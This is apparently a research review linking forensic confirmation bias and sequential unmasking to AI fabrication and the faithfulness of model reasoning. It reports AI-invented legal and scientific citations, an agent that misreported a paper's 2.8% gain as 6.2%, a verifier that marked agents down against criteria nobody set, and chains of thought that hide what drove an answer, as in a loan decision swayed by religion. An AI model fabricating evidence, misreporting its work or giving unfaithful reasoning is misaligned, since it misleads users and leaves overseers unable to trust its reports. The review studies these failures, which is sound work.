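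Withholding the first examiner's conclusion from the verifier has the most direct support. In slides for a talk on cognitive bias, Kukucka (2022) cites a field study by Mattijssen and colleagues of bullet and cartridge case comparisons in real casework. Verifiers who knew the first examiner's conclusion disagreed with it 12.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for blind verifiers. We can't tell from these figures which group was more accurate, because the correct answers in casework are unknown. But unless the two groups received very different cases, much of the non-blind verifiers' agreement with the first examiner came from knowing the examiner's conclusion.

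In a 1984 experiment where the correct answers were known, Larry Miller gave three forged cheques to 12 trained document examiners, four of whom had qualified as experts in court. Six received handwriting from one suspect, along with biasing information about the case. Four of the six wrongly concluded that he had written the signatures, one reached no conclusion, and one correctly ruled him out. The other six received handwriting from three suspects and no information about the case. All six correctly ruled out all three suspects.

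If the same four people would have erred in either group, there was only a 3% chance that all of them would be in the first, so the conditions probably mattered. But Miller changed two things at once, and either change could have prevented the errors. The second group wasn't given the biasing story, and its members compared the trace with several people's samples instead of one suspect's, which forensic scientists call an evidence lineup.

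Withholding information can also reduce accuracy somewhat, as with the blind verifier who was right less often than the trusting one. Gebharter (2026) discusses this tension between reliability and independence as the "criminalist's paradox".

### Adopting the remedy before testing it

Critics noticed the lack of evidence for sequential unmasking almost at once. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed with Krane and colleagues in principle but pointed out that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased. He wrote that if laboratories adopted the procedure anyway, they would not know whether it had done any good.

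Krane and colleagues replied that people tend to see what they expect, and listed eight studies of forensic work that supported this. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, then read the studies. By his account, four of them, including Miller's, had used only students, and one reanalysed data from two of the others. Of the remaining three, one covered 180 mental health experts and found no significant bias. The other two tested five and six fingerprint experts. In the study of six, the examiners abandoned a match five times and switched to a match only once, although reformers fear wrongful matches most.

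Some of this criticism was unfair. Miller's "students" were the trained examiners described above, who were taking college courses part-time. Krane and colleagues also argued that waiting for more data misplaced the burden of proof, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. They concluded, "When in doubt, sequentially unmask." They said this would cost virtually nothing, although their 2008 letter had said that laboratories might eventually need to reorganise.

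Their argument is a reasonable case for taking precautions, but it isn't an answer to Wells, because evidence that examiners are biased doesn't show that changing the order of information reduces their bias.

### Does it help to delay irrelevant information?

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested ordering on its own. Most of their 308 participants had no experience assessing criminals. Each read about a fictitious man sentenced to four years in prison for raping a colleague, then scored him on part of a checklist. The checklist predicts reoffending from a man's age at release and criminal record. The correct score put his risk below average, with a 12% chance of another violent or sexual offence within five years.

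The researchers also wrote details that were not on the checklist but made the man seem dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for his victim. One group never saw these details, another saw them before scoring, and the third saw them after scoring. All three groups scored the man, learned what the correct score implied, and then decided whether the real risk was lower, the same or higher. They also explained their decision in writing, and an assistant who did not know the hypotheses sorted the explanations.

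| When participants saw the irrelevant details | Participants | Departed from the score | Raised the risk, citing details of the case | Raised the risk for general reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 106 | 48% | 0 | 47 |
| Before scoring | 99 | 76% | 56 | 14 |
| After scoring | 103 | 72% | 53 | 17 |

Nearly everyone who departed from the score raised the risk. The irrelevant details made this more common, and delaying them made almost no difference.

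Oberlader and Verschuere measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The data were 21.5 times more probable if the details increased departures from the score than if they had no effect. They were 7.6 times more probable if delaying the details had no benefit than if it reduced the departures. (When the team checked whether it could stop collecting data, before excluding some participants, the figures were 22.76 and 6.45.)

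The evidence against any benefit is weaker among the 232 people who had scored the checklist correctly. In that group, 82% of those who saw the details first departed from the score, compared with 76% of those who saw them later, and the Bayes factor for no benefit fell to 2.75. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but these results are hard to reconcile with one large enough to justify relying on sequencing alone.

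The written explanations provide evidence about post-hoc rationalisation. Among people who never saw the irrelevant details, 44% raised the risk for general reasons, such as a belief that sex offenders often reoffend. Among people who had the details, only 14% to 17% gave general reasons, and more than half cited the details. People were assigned to the groups at random, so many of those who cited the offender's lack of empathy would probably have raised the risk without knowing about it. The details changed some people's verdicts, but they also seem to have given others a better-sounding reason for a verdict they would have reached anyway. Those reasons were not fabricated, since the details were in the file, but the verdicts did not depend on them.

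Requiring examiners to justify any change would not have stopped these participants, who had to justify themselves and did so readily. But it would have helped a reader, because anyone who knows the checklist can see that empathy is not on it and discount the explanation.

A second preregistered experiment, *Blind to the Truth*, produced a similar result in a different kind of assessment. Its 467 participants read a statement by an alleged victim of sexual abuse. They scored it on four criteria from Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a method of checking for features thought to distinguish accounts of real events from invented ones. They then judged whether the statement was credible. Some participants received information about the context before scoring, some received it after scoring, and some did not receive it at all.

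The context did not affect the scores on the four criteria. It strongly biased the final judgement of credibility, and giving it to participants later did not prevent this. In effect, the participants had sound notes on the evidence, but their verdicts still followed the context.

### The dispute over what the experiments tested

Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, lead author of the worksheet paper, published a critique of the first experiment. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) answer three of the critique's objections in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*.

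The first objection is that LSU-E would never have shown participants the irrelevant details, early or late. Oberlader and Verschuere reply that forensic psychologists cannot separate relevant from irrelevant details so neatly. Psychologists have little guidance on what to consider, they often use facts that do not predict reoffending, and German law requires them to assess each case individually. The group that never saw the details received the treatment LSU-E prescribes and did better, so the experiment supports withholding them. But many professionals have to read the whole file, and the only part of the remedy they can still use is reading the irrelevant parts last.

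The critics also objected to telling participants the correct result, which no real expert would learn. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that their participants were laypeople, and that the feedback gave everyone the same starting point. Giving this feedback is a sensible way to study the final judgement, but it removes one way sequencing could have helped.

Finally, the experiment did not measure how people's assessments changed as they received new information, as Oberlader and Verschuere accept. They suggest asking participants to think aloud, and testing, separately and together, the other parts of LSU-E, such as documenting each change. They also want tests with experts, although in their original paper they did not expect experts to behave differently.

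Experts may do better in some tasks. *Professionals experienced with Statement Validity Assessment focus on statement characteristics* (2026) describes a study of 325 German professionals who judged a woman's accusation against a coworker. Some received information suggesting that she had a motive to lie. They paid more attention to the statement itself than to the possible motive, but the study had no novices to compare them with, so it can't show that their experience was the reason.

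LSU-E also encourages examiners to consider alternative hypotheses. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested whether a related technique, a structured comparison of rival explanations, would reduce the tendency to favour one's own side. The 159 participants, who had some knowledge of credibility assessment, acted as expert witnesses in a case of child sexual abuse. The technique had no significant effect on their credibility ratings or on the evidence they selected.

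### Whether sequencing protects the first record

Sequential unmasking was originally meant to stop the suspect's profile from influencing how the analyst reads the crime-scene sample. Neither sequencing experiment could show whether it does this. In the risk experiment, everyone received the correct score as feedback before the final judgement, so a more accurate first score could not have improved the result. In the credibility experiment, the scores were unbiased even when the context came first, so there was no bias for sequencing to prevent.

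The risk experiment does offer weak evidence that irrelevant details bias scoring. Of the 209 people who scored the man without having seen those details, 79% scored him correctly, compared with 68% of the 99 who had already seen them. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 4% of such experiments. But Oberlader and Verschuere did not plan this comparison, and the longer text may simply have made it harder to find the man's age and criminal record.

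These experiments also delayed a different kind of information than fingerprint work does. Examiners need the suspect's print to do the task, but it invites circular reasoning because it shows them what to look for. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) sees the same danger in transcripts and advises that jurors hear an audio recording before reading its transcript. By contrast, learning that a man lacks empathy may make him seem more dangerous, but it does not tell anyone what to look for in his criminal record.

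Research is divided on whether seeing a known print changes an examiner's first analysis of a latent one. In 2007 Schiffer and Champod tested 48 forensic science students and found that neither a known print nor information about the case affected their analysis. Krane and colleagues listed this study among those confirming bias, but Ostrum pointed out that it had found none. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Dror's group as evidence that reference material can bias the analysis. Ulery's group logged changes that examiners made when they saw the known print, which suggests that the first analysis may need protecting. But all of those examiners worked in the same order, so the study could not compare different orders.

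Some laboratories already use the procedure. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite published accounts from forensic entomology, which uses insects to help date deaths, and from firearms and bloodstain work. Kukucka lists the entomology account, by Archer and Wallman, and an earlier one by Found and Ganas as "success stories". Such accounts can show that a working laboratory can follow the steps, but measuring a gain in accuracy requires cases with known answers, which casework rarely provides.

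Laboratories have a reason to adopt LSU-E even without that evidence. Quigley-McBride and colleagues describe a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed steps to reduce bias. Following LSU-E could therefore make an examiner more persuasive without making them more accurate.

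## Invented evidence in AI systems in use

Most counts of fabricated support outside the laboratory cover invented references, which are far easier to expose than the invented features in the Mayfield case.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such incidents. It held 2,334 cases by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people representing themselves.

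The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and the fourth quarter had only 117 cases by 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, but they don't seem to be using AI less. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

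Invented references in scientific papers were still increasing when the main studies' data ended. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team counted only the failures above the rate from before ChatGPT. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar server for the social sciences. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections studied would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

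The suspect references were spread thinly over many papers, and human review removed few of them. When the team traced preprints to their published journal versions, 85.3% of them were still there.

Smaller audits of individual references found the same trend. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified cases at one computing education conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year. The study's manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references from across the field as invented.

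### When a wrong reference counts as fabricated

A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues counted 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in the same archive, PubMed Central, for August 2025 alone, so the two teams must have differed in what they counted or how they counted it.

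Definitions also affect which checker looks best. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a test set of 2,526 references, some real and some with one of 14 kinds of error. Ten kinds describe works that do not exist. The other four describe real works wrongly:

- a paper assigned to the wrong conference
- a preprint cited as if a conference had published it
- an author list cut short without any sign of the cut
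- a preprint with the wrong venue and year

The team scored 20 checkers under three definitions, and the table shows four of the checkers. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means all the verdicts were right and 0 means they were no better than chance.

| Checker | All 14 kinds count as fabricated | Real works with wrong details left out | Flagging a real work counts as a false accusation |
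|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unsettled cases | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Lookup program alone | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |

The combined checker leads under the first two definitions, and the lookup program leads under the third. The combined checker flags 99% of the real works with wrong details, which helps an editor who wants every error found but is a serious fault if a flag means an accusation of fraud. Kim and colleagues wrote the lookup program while designing the test, so they treat its scores as an upper bound. But the two Claude models, which they did not build, also change order under the third definition, though by a tiny margin.

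Conferences do not agree on what counts as a hallucinated reference. ICML, a machine learning conference, told its 2026 reviewers to call a reference hallucinated only if no document with a similar title exists. ICLR, another machine learning conference, also counted "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL, a language-technology conference, made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining the term.

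Even a real, correctly cited source may not support the claim attached to it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a case against a US federal agency and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model could answer yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but another part of the same rule allows 60 days when the government is a party.

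### Flaws that are not there

Models mostly served as writers for these papers and briefs, but a model used as a checker can also invent a flaw in sound work. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, twelve language models without search tools wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of real references, nearly all from machine learning papers. Some smaller models did worse, flagging more than 95% of all references, both real and invented.

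If an editor used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the fewest false alarms, to check 10,000 references of which 200 were invented, it would catch about 95 of the invented ones and wrongly flag about 490 real ones. Newer models may well do better, but even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong flags when nearly all the references are real.

Some of the reasons were false. When the team supplied real biomedical papers from 2026, eleven models flagged between 95% and 100% of them. In 89% of these false alarms, the model cited the date, for example by saying that 2026 was in the future. The models' training data ended before 2026, and they treated anything later as impossible. When the team used papers from 2021 to 2023 instead, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate fell from 100% to 10.5%. The researchers had also tidied these records, so the date was not the only difference. Still, the stated reason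 seems to have produced the verdict, rather than being a post-hoc rationalisation of it.

Models that could query databases made a different error. They tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, although every database has gaps. Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it had access to the lookup program.

Checkers can also fault work for failing to meet requirements that nobody set. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing. The verifier writes a list of criteria for the task, then scores the agent against it. One task was to find a live music event and then songs by the artists. An early version of the verifier added criteria for ticket information and web links, which the user had not requested, and marked the agent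 down for leaving them out.

The same project also had a problem closer to conclusion-first reasoning. At first, the developers asked a model for both the criteria and the scores in a single request. With the agent's work in view, the model wrote lenient criteria that the agent could meet, or fitted them to what the agent had done. The developers called this confirmation bias, and had the model write the criteria from the task alone, before it saw the agent's work. The evidence is a developer's diagnosis, not an experiment, but the remedy is much like the one Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysts.

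### Agents contradicted by their own records

An agent's record of its actions and screenshots makes some fabrications easy to prove. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to investigate an image-captioning model and report notable performance comparisons. The agent opened the abstract of the model's paper, which reports a 2.8% gain on CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match human-written ones. The agent's final answer gave the gain as 6.2%.

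The final answer alone gives a checker no reason to doubt either number. Rosset and colleagues' verifier scores each criterion twice, first from the agent's text and actions alone and then with the relevant screenshots, and looks for discrepancies. The first pass is needed because a model given the screenshots may use them to fill in support for claims the agent never properly made.

It is harder to say how common such inventions are. On one set of web tasks, the benchmark's own checker passed 90.6% of a GPT-5 agent's attempts, while Rosset and colleagues' verifier passed 71.0%. The gap covers every kind of failure, including unfinished tasks, not just invented evidence. Their verifier also rejects nearly a third of the attempts that people judged successful.

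Human annotators also fill gaps in the evidence. Annotators judged a set of attempts, then saw the verifier's reasoning and could revise their judgements. They changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes may have been deference to the verifier, but one annotator described going back to the screenshots for a task about UPS parcel points. The annotator had given the agent credit for listing the services at each point because they sounded like normal UPS services, but none of them appeared in the screenshots. The annotator described the mistake as "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge".

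### Citations attached after the answer

Some AI systems are built to write an answer from memory and then search for a document to cite. Others read documents first, write the answer, and then run a second search for citations. Wallat and colleagues point out that in both designs the citation cannot show how the model reached the answer.

In a third design, the model receives the documents and writes the citations itself. Command R+, which Wallat and colleagues tested in 2024, does this in stages. It predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them, so even in this design a citation may be added after the answer is written.

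Their test of planted words is based on the principle that adding irrelevant text to a document should not change what the model cites if the answer stays the same. When the researchers planted the words in random documents, the model cited those documents in 12% of cases, compared with 57% for documents it had judged relevant but not cited. Matching words therefore mattered much more in a document on the right topic.

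In a third version, they planted the words in documents the model had already cited for something else, and it cited them in 55% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan showed that a high citation rate in this version can be misleading. When they repeated it, the model cited the passage in every case before they planted anything, and cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time afterwards.

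Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training changes this behaviour. They compared a model with three search agents that other teams had made from it by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers. None of the agents cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement is possible. A reward for correct answers does not depend on whether the model cites the passage it used.

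Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the test result may have an innocent explanation. The passage does contain the planted words, and a model told to answer from the passages may cite it for that reason. Wallat and colleagues describe a more direct test, changing the relevant fact in the cited document, but did not run it. If the source on the Harrow Street bridge were changed to give 1976 as the year of closure, a model that had relied on it should either answer 1976 or draw on something else, such as another document or its own memory.

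### Why a model might invent its evidence

A model may invent a quotation to support a verdict it has already reached. Court filings are poor evidence for this explanation, despite containing thousands of apparent examples. A brief argues for a side the client has already chosen, so every invented precedent in it supports that side, whatever made the model invent it.

A conclusion can remain in a court filing after its support is found to be invented. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking the citations. The lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases, which was a person's decision rather than the AI's.

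Faulty recall is a strong alternative explanation for invented evidence. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three older models answer essay questions. A law graduate checked every law and precedent the models mentioned and found that 66.9% of the precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the laws. Patchy knowledge of precedents would explain this gap, but a search for support would not obviously produce more false precedents than false laws. Supplying the relevant laws reduced Claude 3 Opus's share of false mentions from 17.6% to 5.1% and o3's from 30.8% to 22.8%. This reduction doesn't rule out a search for support, because a model trying to support its conclusion would also invent less if it had real material.

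Zhao and colleagues found another sign of imperfect memory. Real researchers named in invented references have on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. Models probably produce a name more readily when it appears often in the training data.

A third possibility is that the task requires a citation or verdict even when the model has no basis for one. Khan and Bhuyan's instructions required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence, though the model could decline to answer. The evidence is clearest for verdicts. When Kim and colleagues' prompt encouraged models to say they were uncertain, Sonnet 4.6's false alarms fell from 12.1% to 1.5%, and GPT-5.1's from 58% to 25%. Sonnet also caught fewer invented references, down from 91% to 67%, so some of its earlier correct verdicts had been guesses too.

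Training may also reward answers that look complete. In the Japanese study, when given no examples or statutes, o3 mentioned about 32 laws and precedents per answer and GPT-4o about 5. Over a third of o3's were false, compared with 12% of GPT-4o's. Yet the legal experts gave o3 an average of 29.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o 16.2. If training rewards came from graders like these, they would favour the model that invented more. But o3's higher score may have come from better reasoning, and the study didn't examine how either model was trained.

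The four explanations predict different responses to a change in the task:

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Search for support | Assign the opposite verdict, with the same source | Invented evidence switches sides |
| Faulty recall | Put the full source in front of the model | Inventions become rare, and those that remain favour neither side |
| Demand for a citation | Accept "no source found" as an answer | Inventions fall while verdicts stay the same |
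| Reward for looking complete | Train copies of one model, penalising invented support in only some of them | Only the penalised copies invent less |

The causes can also combine. A model might be told to give a citation, fail to recall a real one, and invent one that supports its verdict. An experiment would have to vary these conditions together as well as separately.

Published briefs and papers usually cannot show whether a model reached its conclusion before inventing the evidence for it, because they rarely include the prompt, the documents the model had, or its earlier drafts. Agents' logs are better, but even a complete log would be ambiguous. If a checker's invented quotations nearly always agree with its verdicts, it may have invented them to support those verdicts, or it may have misquoted by accident and based its verdicts on the errors. To tell which came first, someone other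 than the checker has to set the verdict, as researchers do when they plant a wrong one.

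## When a language model settles on its answer

A language model gives its answer at the end of its written reasoning, but it may have favoured that answer since the first sentence, or before it began writing. Researchers can estimate when the answer stopped changing, but they have mostly done so with exam questions and puzzles. These have no source document to misquote, so the results apply only indirectly to verifiers.

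### How researchers date a decision

The simplest way to find out when a model settles on its answer is to interrupt its reasoning. A researcher collects a full chain of thought, cuts it off after the first sentence, and adds the usual end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, which the model completes. Repeating this after every sentence produces a series of forced answers. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*.

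A forced answer shows only which option the model favors. Researchers can also record the probability the model gives an answer at each point where they cut off its reasoning, which distinguishes a slight preference from near certainty. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) traces these probabilities sentence by sentence.

The third method does not require interrupting the model. As a model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from these activations. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on its design. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested probes on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, using four-option questions. They found that a probe limited to the activations at a single token predicted the model's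 answers 32% of the time, barely better than guessing. A probe that could draw on the activations from all the text so far averaged 88% across every point in the reasoning.

With any of these methods, a researcher can look for the commitment step, the first step after which the preferred answer no longer changes. Number the steps 1 to n, and let A(i) be the preferred answer after i steps, with A(0) the answer before any reasoning. The commitment step is the smallest c for which

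A(c) = A(c + 1) = … = A(n)

If c is 0, the reasoning never changed the answer.

Suppose a verifier takes ten steps to check the earlier claim that no cars crossed the Harrow Street bridge between 1974 and 1979. The steps and probabilities in this example are invented.

| Step | What the model writes | Probability of "refuted" | Preferred verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.35 | Supported |
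| 1 | The claim covers 1974 to 1979. | 0.38 | Supported |
| 2 | The closure in 1974 was for lorries. | 0.55 | Refuted |
| 3 | But the bridge reopened to all traffic in 1979. | 0.41 | Supported |
| 4 | So it may have been shut to everyone until then. | 0.30 | Supported |
| 5 | The source also mentions cars. | 0.58 | Refuted |
| 6 | They kept using the bridge during the repairs. | 0.95 | Refuted |
| 7 | The repairs presumably lasted until 1979. | 0.93 | Refuted |
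| 8 | Wait, could "cars" mean railway carriages? | 0.90 | Refuted |
| 9 | No, lorries used the bridge, so it carried a road. | 0.94 | Refuted |
| 10 | The claim is refuted. | 0.97 | Refuted |

The commitment step is 5. Step 2 doesn't count, because the verdict flips back at step 3. Figures for how early models decide depend partly on the definition of commitment. Scalena and colleagues use the largest single rise in probability, which comes at step 6. Datta and colleagues also report smoothed results, in which a new answer counts only once it has held for several steps in a row. If the answer must hold for three steps, the commitment step becomes 7.

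A researcher can apply all these definitions only afterwards. At step 5, nobody could have known that the verdict would not flip again.

The probability of the final verdict word does not show when a model settled on its answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that when a judge reasons before giving a verdict, the judge has already stated its conclusion in its reasoning, so the verdict word only copies it. In the bridge example, "refuted" would be almost certain after step 10, however late the model had decided.

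### From planted hints to ordinary prompts

These methods grew out of research on whether chains of thought are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always "(A)". The pattern influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their explanations. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered models' written reasoning or cut it short to test whether the models relied on it. The forced-answer tests of 2026 build on these tests.

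By 2025, many models had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length. Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer in such models' prompts and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. According to Boppana and colleagues, the same work found that reinforcement learning made reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off.

Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time.

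In one example from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which Arcuschin also co-wrote, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application, calling the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern. It approved another application that differed only in a sentence about religion, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The ratio was real, so the model had fabricated nothing, but the ratio cannot explain why the decisions differed. Across all the pairs in which changing the sentence about religion reversed the decision, only 12.4% of responses gave religion as a reason.

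These experiments can expose a hidden influence, but they compare finished answers, so they can't show when in the reasoning the model settled on its answer.

### How often reasoning changes the answer

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its preferred answer in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. But the 32% combines four very different tasks. The table shows, for three of the models, how often the forced answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end.

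| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Maths problems with a numerical answer | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 81% of the maths problems and 2% of the tool choices, so the average doesn't represent either task. The headline figure also seems to come from the smoothed answers. Weighted by the number of queries, answers changed in 31% of cases with smoothing and 37% without it.

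The accuracy figures fit this pattern. Removing all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the maths problems. A model that relies this much on its reasoning has usually not reached its answer before it starts to write.

### A sudden rise in confidence

Scalena and colleagues studied only cases where the reasoning helped. They excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought, and required a large rise in confidence between no reasoning and full reasoning. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on two sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

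Confidence mostly rose in one jump. In gpt-oss-20b's maths solutions, the largest rise after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

Much of the text after the boundary seems to express doubt. Sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common there as before it, so a reader can't use these words to tell whether the answer is still open.

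The team also tested whether the later text mattered. They took gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and changed some of the numbers by one to five. They then forced an answer and compared it with the original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer after changes before the boundary | Same answer after changes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
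| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues' description of the later steps as epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it, is too strong. Their test also treated earlier and later steps differently. When the researchers changed earlier numbers, they deleted the later steps, where the model might have caught the errors. They left the earlier steps intact when they changed later numbers, so the model could still rely on them. The earlier steps probably matter more, but this test exaggerates the difference.

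If the later reasoning steps change little, a model could stop early. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when an answer had become final and stopped the reasoning there. Their abstract reports savings of up to 55%, the highest median for any pairing of model and question set, while their conclusion gives 35%, the figure for gpt-oss-20b on maths. Stopping early also reduced accuracy somewhat. When gpt-oss-20b stopped at the probe's first signal, it saved 39% of its reasoning and kept 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row reduced the saving to 26% but kept 98% of the accuracy.

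### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared how well a probe and a reader could predict a model's answer before the reasoning ended. The reader was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the text of the reasoning so far and had to name the answer that text pointed to, if any. They called the reasoning performative when the probe could predict the answer long before the reader could.

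They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mostly requires recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Their measure compares how quickly the probe and the reader improve as the reasoning goes on. A score near 0 means the two improve together, as expected if the model is working out the answer in its written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference, scoring 0.435 and 0.227.

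In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to the recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. In one of these, on the meaning of the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about Python, however, the model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too.

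Part of the gap between the probe and the reader comes from the reader's instructions. The researchers told the reader not to work out the answer itself and to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly favoured an option. But they gave the same instructions for both sets of questions, so the instructions don't explain why the gap was so much wider on the easy ones.

The confident responses contained about half as many doubts and changes of direction per step as the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that these usually reflect real uncertainty. Within a single response, however, they found no consistent link between when a model voiced a doubt and when the probe's prediction moved. A response with many second thoughts is therefore more likely to come from an uncertain model, but a particular "wait" doesn't establish that the model was still undecided at that point.

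Across DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models derived from it, the larger models' answers to the recall questions tended to be predictable earlier. The same question is easier for a larger model, so today's strongest models may settle on their answers very early in routine checks, though none of these experiments included them.

Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning on questions that a model could answer without reasoning. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the difficulty of the task, but they had removed those questions, so the two results may not conflict.

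A broader study also found large differences between tasks. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven sets of questions. At each step, they checked whether the model's activations already favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement ranged from 91% on one set of logic problems to 28% on a planning task. Because the method tracks only the correct answer, it would count a model that had settled on a wrong answer as undecided.

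Li and colleagues classify 58% of the mismatches as "confabulated" steps. Here the term means only that the model kept writing after the measured probability had stopped changing, so the steps may be entirely true.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and LLM judges

None of these experiments asked a model to check a claim against a source. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a task with a verdict, but the model was solving sums rather than checking anyone's work. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even by filling in a five-line form with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of yes or no.

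At every token before the verdict, the researchers computed how probable the model made each verdict if it had to write one next. They combined the two probabilities into a single number:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive δ favours yes, and a δ of 2 gives yes a probability of about 88%. The model counted as committed from the first token at which δ reached 2 for an eventual yes, or −2 for an eventual no, and after which the preferred verdict did not change.

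On this form, the model committed to its answer an average of 17.4 tokens before the verdict, in responses of about 43 tokens. On another task, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, the lead was 31.1 tokens. A rerun with tighter control of the format cut these leads to 3.5 and 13.7 tokens. The 3.5-token lead may mean very little. The original form has the model write "even" or "odd" on the line just above the verdict, so if the rerun kept that line, the model had in effect already given its answer.

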